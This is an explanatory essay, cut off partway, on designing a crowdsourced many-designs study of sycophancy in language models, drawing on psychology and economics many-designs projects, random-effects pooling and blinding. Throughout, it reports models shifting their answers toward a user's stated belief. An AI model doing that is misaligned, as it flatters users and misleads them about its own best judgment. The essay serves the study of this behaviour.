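# How to design a crowdsourced many-designs study of a safety-relevant behaviour in language models

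## What a many-designs study is and what changes when language models are the subjects

In a many-designs study, independent teams each design their own experiment to test the same hypothesis, and the project runs all the experiments and pools the results. Psychologists and economists use the format to find out how much a finding depends on the choice of experimental design. An ordinary study can't show this because it contains only one experiment. Comparing published studies is not much better, because journals favour positive results and labs also differ in whom they recruit and how they analyse their data.

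The same problem is worse for people who test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. If changing labels can have that effect, two research teams who write entirely different tests of the same behaviour have little reason to expect the same answer.

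### From a construct to a number

Sycophancy is, roughly, a model's tendency to side with its user rather than give its own best answer. It is a construct, meaning an abstract property that researchers can observe only through a concrete test. An operationalization is the manipulation and the measure that a test uses to produce data about the construct.

Researchers measure sycophancy in many ways, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tabulates fourteen earlier operationalizations beside its own. Some studies state a user's opinion and measure how far the model's answer moves towards it. Others let the model answer first, dispute the answer, and count retractions. The term now also covers flattery about personal conduct. One dataset in *SyPS* (2026) consists of forum posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and a model is scored as sycophantic if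 it says they were not.

The choice of design matters even within a single study. Huang and Zhang gave models short moral vignettes, asked for a verdict, and then replied with one line of pushback. GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38.1 percentage points when the line asserted the opposite verdict with fair confidence, but by 4.7 points when the line expressed only hedged doubt. Both results are reasonable measures of GPT-5 mini's sycophancy.

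An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, defined by the comparison, the outcome and the cases covered. Huang and Zhang compare conversations containing the user's pushback with otherwise identical conversations without it. The outcome is the share of replays in which the final verdict differs from the earlier one, and the cases are 240 vignettes. Changing only the cases can greatly change the result. The confident opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points across all the vignettes, but by 91.7 points across the ten on which the model had already been inconsistent, giving its minority verdict at least 4 times in 21 before any pushback.

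### The running example

The running example is the question *Does a user's stated belief change how often a language model endorses that belief?* Every design compares a condition in which the user states the belief with one in which they don't. In a minimal design, a user asks whether a town should move its library online, and in one condition adds that they think it should. If the model answers yes 40% of the time without the added line and 55% of the time with it, the effect is +15 percentage points. A negative effect would mean that the model endorses the belief less often when the user states it.

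The wording is deliberately neutral. It predicts no direction and leaves out the word "sycophancy", because a team that knows the expected answer may build materials that confirm it. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, gave their design teams non-directional questions for the same reason.

Neutral wording also leaves open whether a positive effect is a fault. A user's stated belief is a little evidence, so a model should sometimes shift its answer towards it. The model may also draw other information from the added line. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes a pricing experiment in which researchers told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5, and the model assumed that the whole market had shifted, including competitors' prices. Lin argues that a model reconstructs an entire scenario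 from whatever the prompt contains. A model that reads "I think the library should move online" may likewise infer something about the town. Human participants draw inferences too, but an experimenter can keep them from knowing what varies between conditions.

### Many labs, many analysts, many designs

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) separates three sources of disagreement between results, according to what each crowdsourced project lets vary.

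In a many-labs project, different laboratories run the same design and analysis on different groups of people. This isolates population heterogeneity, which is variation in the true effect across the groups tested. Psychology's Many Labs replications are the standard example. When the subjects are language models, each model corresponds to a group, so running one sycophancy benchmark on a dozen models already measures something like population heterogeneity.

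A many-analysts project gives the same finished dataset to separate teams to measure analytical heterogeneity, which is the variation in results that comes from analysing the same data in different ways. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) summarises the best-known example, in which 29 teams used the same records to judge whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Some disagreement like this is spurious, because one team may report an odds ratio and another a difference in risk. Bertran and colleagues therefore fixed the estimand in advance when they repeated the exercise with AI agents as the analysts, and the agents' conclusions still diverged. In the running example, a many-analysts project would give several teams the same transcripts and let each decide how to count a refusal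 or a half-hearted "you may be right".

Many-designs projects vary the experiment itself to measure design heterogeneity, which is the variation in the true effect from one design to another, beyond sampling error. Landy and colleagues ran one with fifteen teams, and Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, ran one with forty-five designs. To isolate the effect of design, the coordinators have to hold other sources of variation constant. Huber and colleagues allocated participants at random from one pool and applied a standard analysis to every experiment. Researchers sometimes conflate many-designs and many-analyst studies. For example, Bertran and colleagues list the project by Landy and colleagues as a many-analyst study, although its teams designed experiments rather than analysing a shared dataset.

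### The random-effects model

The usual way to pool such results is the random-effects model. For design *i*,

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the effect that design *i* produced, and μ is the average true effect over all the designs that a competent team might have written. The difference between design *i*'s true effect and that average is uᵢ, which has variance τ² across designs. Sampling error, eᵢ, comes from chance in which questions the team drew and which answers the model generated.

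Take some invented numbers for the running example, in percentage points, with μ = 10 and τ = 8.

| Design | μ | uᵢ | True effect in this design | eᵢ | Observed yᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +6 | 16 | −2 | 14 |
| B | 10 | −12 | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| C | 10 | +1 | 11 | −4 | 7 |

Design B's true effect has the opposite sign, but a researcher sees only the last column, where it looks like a weak version of the same finding.

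The main reason to run a many-designs study is that averaging across designs reduces the error from both eᵢ and uᵢ, while collecting more data within one design reduces only eᵢ. Suppose each design puts 400 independent questions in each condition and the model endorses the belief about half the time. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.5 points, and a single design's result typically differs from μ by √(8² + 3.5²), or 8.7 points. With a hundred times as many questions, the standard error falls to 0.35 points, but the typical difference from μ falls only to 8.0. Averaging 25 designs of the original size reduces it to 1.7.

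Heterogeneity also affects how much confidence a single positive result justifies. Holzmeister and colleagues consider hypotheses that have a 30% chance of being true, tested with 90% power at the 5% level. Without heterogeneity, a significant result raises that chance to 88.5%. If heterogeneity doubles the real uncertainty, a significant result raises the chance that the hypothesis holds for the average population, design and analysis to 49.2%. They treat the three kinds of heterogeneity as variances that add up, so τ² is the sum of the population, design and analytical variances.

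### How models differ from human participants

In the human studies, each participant took only one team's design for any given hypothesis, and random allocation made the groups alike on average. A language model can take every design, because each request can start from a blank conversation and nothing carries over from one experiment to the next. The coordinators can therefore run every design on every model and see whether a design choice affects models differently, which an average may hide. For example, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a preregistered study on LessWrong, tested six models inside software that splits a task into pieces and hands them to separate model calls. Averaged over the models, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose by about two points, but it fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

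Repeated answers are also easy to collect. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays, far more than a psychology department could pay human participants to complete. But a thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a thousand participants, because they share whatever is peculiar to that model and, if they all respond to one question, whatever is peculiar to that question. Lin's workflow paper warns that treating them as independent inflates false positives, and advises planning the sample around the number of independent units. In the terms of the model above, repetition makes eᵢ small, which can make a single design's result look more precise than it is.

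Separate models are much scarcer. Huang and Zhang's eleven models came from three companies. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard corrections for clustered data, and estimates that a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% when a panel has 11 to 20 models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and confined its conclusions to those six. A study with forty designs and ten models could therefore provide a good deal of evidence about designs but rather little about language models as a population.

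Resemblance between models probably makes this worse, though it's unclear by how much. oswarld's newsletter *AI keeps getting smarter but it's starting to think alike* reports research in which more than 70 models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. For example, several compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. But models that produce similar metaphors may still differ in sycophancy. In Huang and Zhang's data, Claude Opus 5 hardly moved under either kind of pushback, while Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company, was among the models most easily moved by a stated opinion. Coordinators should treat models from the same company as distinct but not independent draws.

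The models under study can change within months. The LessWrong study tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in February 2026. By October neither was in Huang and Zhang's panel, which had Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra was added after they had fixed their main tests. Companies also alter models without changing the name. Evidence of a test's reliability therefore doesn't carry over to new versions, as Lin observes in *From Prompts to Constructs*. A psychologist repeating an experiment can recruit new people from much the same population, but someone repeating a study of a commercial model may find that the model no longer exists. For this reason, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) names its stored measurements, rather than a new round of queries, as the reference for its numbers.

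The difference that most threatens the format is that teams can easily try a design before they submit it. With human participants, each trial run takes weeks and costs money. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, estimates that testing one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so anyone could have picked a version that gave the result they wanted.

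Huber and colleagues say that one advantage of the many-designs format is that it rules out p-hacking, the practice of trying variants until one gives a significant result. But teams can still do something similar before they submit a design, by running private trials of several versions. The random-effects model assumes that the designs are a fair sample of what competent teams would write. Suppose instead that each team writes five versions whose true effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and submits the one with the largest effect. The pooled average then rises by about 5.8 points, and adding queries or teams will not reveal the error. A neutral research question gives teams less reason to select this way, though they may still prefer a striking result. Banning trial runs would be a poor solution because they also catch broken prompts. Vaccaro accepts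 that prompt development is often legitimate, and asks researchers to disclose how many versions they tried.

### What exists so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a many-designs study of a safety construct in language models. Yet Anthropic, writing about its tests of OpenAI's models, acknowledged that no single research team can explore the full space of useful evaluations.

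Leider's *Project Silicon* is the closest in structure to a many-designs study of language models. It invites researchers in economics and operations management to contribute unpublished experiments, which the organisers run on all the leading models. However, the aim is to learn whether models can simulate people, and each experiment has its own hypothesis, so differences between the results would reflect both the design and the question.

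Existing research on safety is closer in subject but less similar in method. Huang and Zhang varied the pushback, the answer format and the earlier answer within one team's framework. The LessWrong study covered four safety benchmarks and had one author. That author also describes a small many-labs exercise from late 2024 in which government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same mathematics test to the same model and got different results. The institutes traced the gap to how they had extracted the answers and how long they had let the model write. Their results differed even though they had agreed on the design and were measuring something easier to measure than sycophancy.

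## How the 2020 psychology study blinded its fifteen design teams

The study by Landy and colleagues started from five unpublished psychological findings, so the design teams couldn't look up how the original experiments had worked or what they had found. The coordinators emailed colleagues who worked on moral judgment and asked whether they had early evidence for an effect that other groups could test. Three of the five effects came from the coordinators' own research.

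The fifteen teams had one to five members each, ranging from graduate students to full professors. They supplied 64 sets of materials, 12 or 13 for each hypothesis, including the five original sets. Every design had to run as an online survey of five minutes or less. Its main test had to be a simple comparison or, for the fifth hypothesis, a correlation.

In the first run, 7,500 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, completed the survey. Each received one randomly chosen design per hypothesis. The coordinators then repeated the entire exercise with 7,500 people from PureProfile, a survey firm, and believed that nobody had replicated a whole crowdsourced project this way before.

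The table gives each question roughly as the teams received it, the answer the original researchers had predicted, and the pooled results. Effects are in Cohen's *d*, except in the last row, which gives correlations. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Positive numbers are in the direction the original researchers predicted. τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across designs.

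| Question | Prediction | Pooled effect, first run | Pooled effect, second run | τ, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people say that they have automatic negative associations with stereotyped groups? | Yes | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| Do people trust negotiators who open with an extreme offer more, less or the same? | Less | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Does working without needing the money help or harm a person's moral reputation? | Help | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
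| Which adds more to opposition to performance-enhancing drugs, the law or the league's rules? | The league's rules | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Do people who judge by moral rules differ in happiness from people who judge by outcomes? | Rule-followers are happier | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

### What the teams did not know

The teams did not know one another's designs, the original method and result, or the direction the original researchers had predicted. Each form of blinding guards against a different bias.

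Hiding the other designs stops teams from converging. If one team sees another's scenario and adapts it, the two designs share whatever is odd about that scenario. The study then understates how much designs vary, and its average is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent designs. In the invented numbers for the running example, averaging 25 independent designs left a typical error of 1.7 percentage points. If borrowing made the designs' deviations from the average correlate at 0.2, that error would rise to 3.9 points.

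Hiding the original method and result stops teams from copying a procedure that is already known to work. When Landy and colleagues combined the two runs, all five effects replicated with the original materials, but three of them had no overall support across the full set of designs. If all fifteen teams had imitated the originals, they might well have reported support for all five effects, and they would have repeated the originals' flaws. For example, the original prejudice questions asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings that they couldn't prevent, and Landy and colleagues later concluded that this phrasing may have nudged people towards agreeing.

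Landy and colleagues rewrote each prediction as an open question, which hid the predicted direction and so stopped teams from building materials that favoured it. For example, "Negotiators who make extreme first offers are trusted less" became a question about whether people trust them more, less or the same. Even people with no stake in a theory can bias materials towards it. When undergraduates received one of two hypotheses about consciousness at random and then wrote the test sentences themselves, their sentences tended to favour the hypothesis they had received.

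Teams given an open question aren't told what the original researchers predicted, but they may still guess the answer. Most people would guess that an outrageous opening offer reduces trust, and in the first run all thirteen designs on that question gave results in that direction. It is much harder to guess whether a league's rules matter more than the law, and the designs on that question gave results in both directions. This could be because the first effect is real and the second is not, or because teams tended to confirm whatever they could guess. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

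The blinding was also incomplete. Four of the fifteen teams included people who had written original materials. Some contributed only those originals, but others also wrote new designs. The team behind the happiness hypothesis wrote a shortened version of its own test, knowing what it was supposed to show. The original gave correlations of .15 and .08 in the two runs, while the short version gave .00 and −.08, so knowing the expected result was evidently not enough to reproduce it. Coordinators, who presumably knew the predictions, also sat on four teams, two of which wrote new designs. One of those two produced the only significant reversal on the needless-work question, so there's little sign that inside knowledge inflated the results. Still, keeping coordinators out of the design work would have been cleaner.

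Another weakness is that the coordinators recruited the teams through their own professional networks, which they acknowledge may have made the designs more alike. Limiting the designs to short online surveys would have had the same effect. The τ values in the table are therefore probably low estimates of how much psychologists' designs would differ if anyone could enter and use any method.

### How far the designs disagreed

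The pooled results supported two of the five predictions, those about extreme offers and needless work. The happiness correlation was significant in the first run but not the second. It was only .04 with both runs combined, and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against it.

The variation between designs was more striking than the averages. Landy and colleagues report that, for four of the five hypotheses, different designs gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions. They attribute all four to the first run, but their design-by-design results show three in each run: prejudice, needless work and drugs in the first, and prejudice, drugs and happiness in the second. The total is four only when the two runs are combined. For the fifth hypothesis, on extreme offers, no design gave a significant reversal, but the first-run effects still ranged from 0.06 to 2.41. The narrowest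 range for any hypothesis in either run was −0.37 to 0.26, for drugs in the second run.

Two designs on prejudice gave effects in opposite directions. One team asked people whether they agreed that they had automatic negative associations with stigmatized groups. On average people disagreed, which gave an effect of −0.69. Another team asked for people's first reactions to a list of groups and compared the ratings of minorities with those of majorities. People rated the minorities more negatively, which gave an effect of 0.42. A researcher who had run only one of these designs would have concluded that Americans deny automatic prejudice or that they admit it, depending on the design.

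Landy and colleagues used intraclass correlations to test whether some teams were generally better than others at getting effects. These correlations estimate how much of the variation in results lies between groups rather than within them. When they grouped the first-run results by hypothesis, the correlation was .40, so knowing which hypothesis a design tested helped to predict its effect. When they grouped the results by team, it was −.13. A negative value means that the teams' averages differed less than expected from the scatter within each team, so knowing who wrote a design did not help to predict its result. The second run gave similar figures, .32 and −.18.

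This is a weak test of skill, because each team made at most six designs and the hypotheses covered quite different topics. The result held when the analysis included only the three hypotheses about moral judgment, though that left even fewer designs per team. Recruiting eminent teams for a new study probably won't make the designs agree. Large differences remained after the analysis accounted for hypothesis and team, with a τ of about 0.49, and only more designs will average those out.

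### Why the second run matters

A wide spread of results could be an accident of who happened to take each survey. The second run tests this. In the terms of the random-effects model, the same materials with new people keep each design's own deviation uᵢ but bring a new sampling error eᵢ. If the error has the same variance σ² both times, the expected correlation between the runs is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

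If the designs didn't truly differ, τ and the expected correlation would both be zero. With the running example's invented values, a τ of 8 points and a standard error of 3.5, the expected correlation would be .84.

Across all 64 designs, the correlation between the two runs was .92, so the differences between designs are not noise. The two prejudice designs described above gave −0.69 and 0.42 in the first run and −0.66 and 0.41 in the second.

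The correlation of .92 is slightly inflated because it covers all five hypotheses. Extreme offers produced large effects in both runs, which would raise the correlation even if the designs within each hypothesis had been interchangeable. But the correlation is still substantial within single hypotheses, at about .97 for extreme offers, .75 for drugs and .62 for happiness, calculated from the published effects. It is highest where the true effects vary most, as the formula predicts.

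Joe and Uri (2019) ran a cleaner test of the same idea in *Heterogeneity Is Replicable*, a post on the methods blog Data Colada. They showed people a rounded shape and a jagged one, and asked them to match the shapes to two Dutch names, a girl's and a boy's. They made 50 versions with different pairs of names and ran them all twice, nearly two years apart. The effects varied a great deal between pairs. They then shuffled the individual answers between waves 10,000 times to estimate how well the two waves should agree if each pair had one fixed true effect. The expected correlation was .79, and the actual one was .77. So designs can produce very different results even if each one gives the same result when repeated.

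Effects can shrink between two runs of a study and still correlate highly. Landy and colleagues found that 21 of the 64 effects were significantly smaller in their second run than in the first, and only one was significantly larger. They suspect that the two survey populations differed, but couldn't identify how. A replication should therefore report the change in average effect as well as the correlation.

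It also doesn't show which part of a design matters. Each team's materials were identical in both runs, apart from one corrected coding error, so a stable difference could come from the team's basic idea or from one unlucky phrase. This distinction will matter more for language models. If the coordinators of the running example sent the same 400 questions to the same model twice, the results would agree almost perfectly, and any effect of the particular questions chosen would look like an effect of the design. A second run should therefore use new questions, written or drawn by the same procedure as the first set.

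### Were the outlying designs just bad?

Perhaps the designs disagreed only because some teams wrote poor materials. Landy and colleagues could check this because the 141 researchers who forecast the results also rated, from 0 to 10, how informative a test each design provided. Designs with higher ratings produced larger effects in the predicted direction, with a correlation of .31.

This gives the objection some support, but the raters may have favoured designs they expected to confirm the original predictions. They had seen those predictions, and they judged each design in the same sitting in which they forecast its result. If poor materials mainly add noise, they should pull effects towards zero, and designs with higher ratings should show larger effects regardless of sign. The correlation between ratings and absolute effect size was only .20, and it wasn't statistically significant.

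The more direct check was to drop the 18 designs rated below 5 on average and repeat the analysis. The same two hypotheses were supported. In the first run, the spread (τ²) hardly changed for extreme offers (0.61 to 0.60), needless work (0.09 to 0.11) and drugs (0.04 to 0.05). For prejudice it fell from 0.28 to 0.19 in the first run but barely moved in the second. The happiness designs no longer differed significantly in the first run, but they still did in the second.

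The prejudice designs again show why better materials don't remove the disagreement. A sceptic could fairly dismiss the design with the effect of −0.69, which was among the 18 low-rated ones, but the raters approved of both the design that compared minorities with majorities and one that asked people how strongly they associated, for example, old age with bad and youth with good. The second gave an effect of −0.39 because people's answers fell below "moderately", the midpoint of the scale. Both are sensible ways to measure whether people report bias, but the first uses another social group as its benchmark and the second uses the middle of a scale.

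Poor materials therefore explain some of the spread for prejudice and perhaps happiness, and very little elsewhere. Raters also miss problems, since all five original designs scored above 5, including the prejudice questions whose wording Landy and colleagues came to doubt. For a study of language models, it makes sense to collect ratings before any results exist, from people who haven't been told which direction to expect, and to report the pooled effect with and without the low-rated designs. Using the ratings to exclude designs from the start would give the raters' expectations too much influence.

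### Which blinds can survive a famous hypothesis

Landy and colleagues suggest that a many-designs study is most worthwhile for important findings established with one particular method and whose robustness is of general interest. Sycophancy in language models fits this description well, at least for the better-known tests. But such findings are also the hardest to hide from design teams. Anyone qualified to design a sycophancy test will recognise the topic and expect models to move towards the user's belief.

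Teams can still be kept blind to each other's designs, because this depends on sealed submissions and not on ignorance of the field. However, teams that use the same AI assistant may produce similar designs without communicating.

A study of language models can only partly blind its teams to the original method and result, because there's no single original to hide and the published tests are easy to find. A team may adapt one of them, even unintentionally, and the pool could end up with a dozen variants of the same benchmark. The coordinators can't prevent this, but they can reveal it by asking each team which published tests its members have written or used, and which one its design most resembles. They can also run some existing benchmarks themselves, as Landy and colleagues did with the original materials, but keep the results out of the main average. If the benchmarks show much larger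 effects than the new designs, that would suggest the known methods' success is partly due to selection.

The coordinators can still withhold the list of model snapshots, and what they learned from their own trial runs, until every design is final. Teams can try their prompts on a popular chatbot, but if they don't know which models the study will use, they can't tune their designs to them.

The blinding to direction is mostly lost, so it would be misleading to describe the teams as blind. The neutral question is still worth using, because it gives teams no reason to think the coordinators want a positive effect and leaves room for designs in which the effect might be negative. The coordinators should ask each team at submission which direction it expects. If nearly all of them expect a positive effect, readers will know that the blinding failed. If a fair number don't, the coordinators can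 compare the two groups' results, though the groups are self-selected and may differ in other ways. For a real directional blind, a project could add a second research question with no obvious answer, such as whether a belief stated before a question influences the model more than one stated after it. This would test a different hypothesis, but it would show how designs turn out when teams can't easily guess the result.

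The coordinators can also blind the scoring, which matters more here than it did in the psychology study. Landy and colleagues' participants mostly ticked points on a scale, which left little to judge. A model's answer may run to several paragraphs, and someone has to decide whether it endorses the belief. *The researcher as a source of bias*, a textbook chapter on evaluating interventions, notes that some assessments are more objective than others and that it isn't always feasible to keep people unaware of who is in which group. It recommends guarding against bias in the assessments where possible.

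A human or model scorer that is told the user stated the belief may read a lukewarm answer as flattery. The coordinators can avoid this by giving the scorer only the question, the belief written as a plain statement, and the answer, in the same format for both conditions. Some answers will still reveal the condition, such as by opening with "I agree with you". Editing those phrases out could remove the behaviour under study, so it's better to leave them in and report how often they occur. Designs that ask for a bare yes or no avoid the problem.

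The blinding clause for the running example could then read:

Coordinators will give every team the same question: *Does a user's stated belief change how often a language model endorses that belief?* They will not suggest an expected direction or use the word "sycophancy" in project materials. Until all designs are final, teams may not see each other's designs, and coordinators will not reveal the model snapshots or any trial results. Coordinators may not submit designs. With its design, each team will state the direction it expects, the published tests its members have written or used, and the test its design most resembles. Coordinators will report existing benchmarks separately from the pooled effect. Scorers will not be told whether the user stated the belief, and coordinators will report how many answers reveal it. If a team breaks a blind, coordinators will disclose the breach and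 report the pooled effect with and without that team's design.

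## How the 2023 economics study chose and ran forty-five designs

Huber and colleagues recruited design teams by advertising on academic mailing lists and social media, whereas Landy and colleagues found theirs through their own contacts. Huber and colleagues accepted anyone who met a few stated conditions, then chose at random which designs to run.

The study's organisers asked the teams, "Does competition affect moral behavior?" Adam Smith thought markets civilise people, while Karl Marx expected markets to alienate people and make them dishonest. In a well-known experiment, more participants gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave mixed results.

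### From an open call to 45 experiments

The coordinators filed a first analysis plan in April 2021, before they invited anyone. A team could have one or two members. At least one needed a PhD in economics, psychology or a related field, and at least one needed to have written an experimental paper, which could be a working paper. Nobody could join two teams and each team could enter only one design, so no researcher could submit several variations on a favourite method. The #ManyDesigns *overview* page, which set out these terms, estimated the total work at two to three weeks per team.

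The coordinators invited 102 teams to submit a design, and 95 did. Each team filled in #ManyDesigns' *template for pre-registration*, which had fields for the two conditions, the outcome measure, the exact regression, any exclusions, and the experiment's length and payments. The coordinators checked that the designs met the rules and then drew 50 at random with a preregistered script.

The selected teams had about three months to program their experiments. Four never delivered the software. A fifth dropped out when a pilot showed that its design couldn't run on Prolific, the website the project used to recruit participants. The remaining 45 designs had 90 conditions in total.

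Data collection took ten weekday afternoons in January 2022. All participants arrived at the same welcome page, and the software then randomly assigned them to conditions in batches of four. It used batches because some experiments involved groups interacting in real time, and a participant sent alone to one of 90 conditions might have waited a long time for partners. 18,123 people finished, about 400 per design. Their age, sex, employment and country did not differ significantly between designs.

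### Why the coordinators drew designs at random

When every submitted design has the same chance of selection, the average true effect of the selected designs differs from that of the whole pool only by luck. For *n* designs drawn from a pool of *N*, the typical difference is

τ × √((1/n) × (1 − n/N))

With the study's estimated τ of 0.169 and 45 of the 95 designs, this comes to about 0.018 in Cohen's *d*. The results therefore support a claim about all 95 designs, including the 50 that nobody ran. This assumes that the five lost designs were not unusual. If complicated experiments were more likely to fail, the final 45 over-represent simple ones.

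Before data collection, each team rated ten other designs from 0 to 10 on how informative a test they provided. Huber and colleagues later analysed the better-rated and worse-rated halves separately. The better-rated half had an average effect of −0.043, which wasn't statistically significant, and a τ of 0.098. The worse-rated half had an average effect of −0.132 and a τ of 0.212. If the coordinators had run only the better-rated half, they would have reported no clear effect and much less disagreement between designs. That might fairly describe the designs researchers rate highly, but it would poorly represent the full range of designs they write.

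A random draw can't correct for who entered. Three quarters of the researchers in the final teams worked in Europe, and most had presumably heard of the project through academic channels. Extending the results from the 95 submitted designs to every design that a competent team might write requires assuming that the submitted designs are representative.

### What the rules gained and lost

The teams could define competition and moral behaviour however they liked, but every design had to follow the same rules.

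| Rule | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One condition with competition and one without | Every design gives one effect, which coordinators can pool | No design can compare different kinds or degrees of competition |
| Each participant takes only one condition | Participants are less likely to guess the comparison and adjust their behaviour | Each design needs more participants for the same precision |
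| No deception | Designs qualify for a fast ethics review | Teams can't invent a rival or give false rankings |
| Real payments, with an average of at most £3.00 per person | Choices have consequences, and the budget is predictable | The stakes are small |
| Online, in English, at most 15 minutes | All designs can share one pool of participants | Nobody competes face to face or against people they know |
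| About 400 participants | Each design has a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 at the 5% level | A design with a noisy outcome gets no extra participants |
| No screening out of assigned participants | All designs keep comparable samples | Teams must write for everyone in the pool |

The coordinators chose 400 participants per design partly because fifty designs of that size would need 20,000 participants, a number they thought they could afford and Prolific could supply. They also cared more about the average and spread of results across designs than about whether any single design gave a significant result.

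Most of the rules in the table excluded designs that might have given unusual results, so they probably reduced the spread that the project was trying to measure. Huber and colleagues acknowledge this and say that laboratory or field experiments might have given different effects. Their τ of 0.169 is near the bottom of the range of 0.14 to 0.78 that Holzmeister and colleagues found across eleven estimates of design heterogeneity. The other ten come from Landy and colleagues, whose designs had an average τ of about 0.4 for the four hypotheses measured in Cohen's *d*. Tighter rules could explain part of that gap, but the two projects also differed in their hypotheses, recruitment and analysis.

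### Two experiments on the same question

The rules still allowed designs to vary widely. In one design, participants had five minutes to solve as many matrix puzzles as they could, then reported their own scores. They received £0.10 for every answer they claimed to have got right. In the competition condition, they received another £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen participant. The measure of immoral behaviour was the difference between the reported score and the real one.

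Another team put participants in groups of four and had them convert words into numbers for five minutes. In the competition condition, participants received symbolic medals according to their rank, while the control group learned nothing about how they had done. Afterwards everyone received 100 tokens, worth £0.75, and could give each of the others up to 30 tokens or take up to 30 away, at a cost of one token. The team measured moral behaviour as the average amount given or taken away.

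Participants in the puzzle experiment can win by lying, so it tests whether people cheat to get ahead. In the medal experiment, participants make the moral choice after the contest is over, and winning pays nothing, so it tests whether a contest leaves people more or less generous. Knowing the result of one experiment would not be enough to predict the result of the other.

Each manipulation also changes something besides competition. The puzzle experiment raises how much money people can earn by lying, and the medal experiment tells people their rank. This is hard to avoid because any form of competition a team chooses has side effects.

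### Two analyses of the same data

Huber and colleagues analysed each experiment in two ways. In approach A they used the team's preregistered regression, with the team's choice of control variables and exclusions. In approach B they used the same regression for all 45 designs, with no control variables or exclusions. They specified approach B after the teams had submitted their designs but before any data came in.

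| | Approach A: each team's analysis | Approach B: standard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect (*d*) | −0.085 | −0.086 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.147 to −0.022 | −0.144 to −0.027 |
| *p*-value | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| τ | 0.185 | 0.169 |

Negative numbers mean that competition made behaviour less moral. Both approaches use the same experiments, so any difference between the columns comes from the analysis. If design and analytical variances add up, the difference between the two values of τ² implies that about 17% of the variance in approach A comes from the teams' analytical choices and the rest from their designs. This share is a rough estimate because the confidence intervals for the two τ values overlap almost completely. It would probably have been larger if the teams had not all been required to use a linear regression with a single indicator for competition.

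The comparison also shows that a result's significance label can change when the estimate barely does. The project had preregistered 0.005 as its threshold for statistical significance and called p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". The pooled effect was suggestive under approach A and significant under approach B, though the two effect estimates differ by 0.001.

### How little one design can tell

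Under approach B, seven of the 45 designs gave a negative effect that was significant at the 5% level, two gave a significant positive effect, and 36 gave neither. The true effects varied across designs with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.169, which is larger than the average standard error of a single design, 0.108. With both sources of variation combined, a single design's result has a standard deviation of √(0.108² + 0.169²), or 0.200. If someone had picked one design at random and run it on 400 people, its result would have had a 95% chance of falling between −0.477, a fairly large corrupting effect, and 0.308, a moderate improving one.

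Even an infinite sample would only narrow the range to −0.415 to 0.246. If the true effects are normally distributed, about three in ten designs have a true effect opposite in sign to the average.

Huber and colleagues say that the smallest effect a single design can detect with 80% power at the 5% level is 0.302, however large the design. That seems too optimistic, because the figure takes into account only the sampling error of 0.108. If the error can't fall below τ, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.47, more than five times the pooled effect. By the same arithmetic, detecting an average effect of 0.086 with 80% power takes about 42 designs of 400 people each, so the project's 45 were only just enough.

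They prefer τ to I², another common measure of heterogeneity, which gives the share of the variation in results that sampling error can't explain. Here I² was 72.8% under approach B, but it rises with the sample size even when the differences between designs stay the same. This is a serious drawback with language models, because coordinators can push I² towards 100% for almost any set of designs by collecting enough answers.

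### What might explain the spread

The peer ratings give limited support to the idea that only the poor designs disagreed, in which case better materials would solve the problem. In a regression, the ratings explained essentially none of the variation in the effects. The two halves' average effects, −0.043 and −0.132, differ by only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. The difference in their τ values is more interesting, because a regression on the average effect wouldn't detect it. Poorly rated designs may produce more variable effects. But the effects of the better half still varied more than chance would predict, and with about ten ratings per design, the ratings must have been noisy.

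Huber and colleagues also coded three features of each design. The first was the kind of moral behaviour measured, which was cheating or deception in 23 designs, donations to charity in nine, generosity to other participants in nine, and something else in four. The other two were whether the competition offered a monetary prize and whether behaving immorally could help someone win. Together the three features explained only 6.4% of the heterogeneity under approach B.

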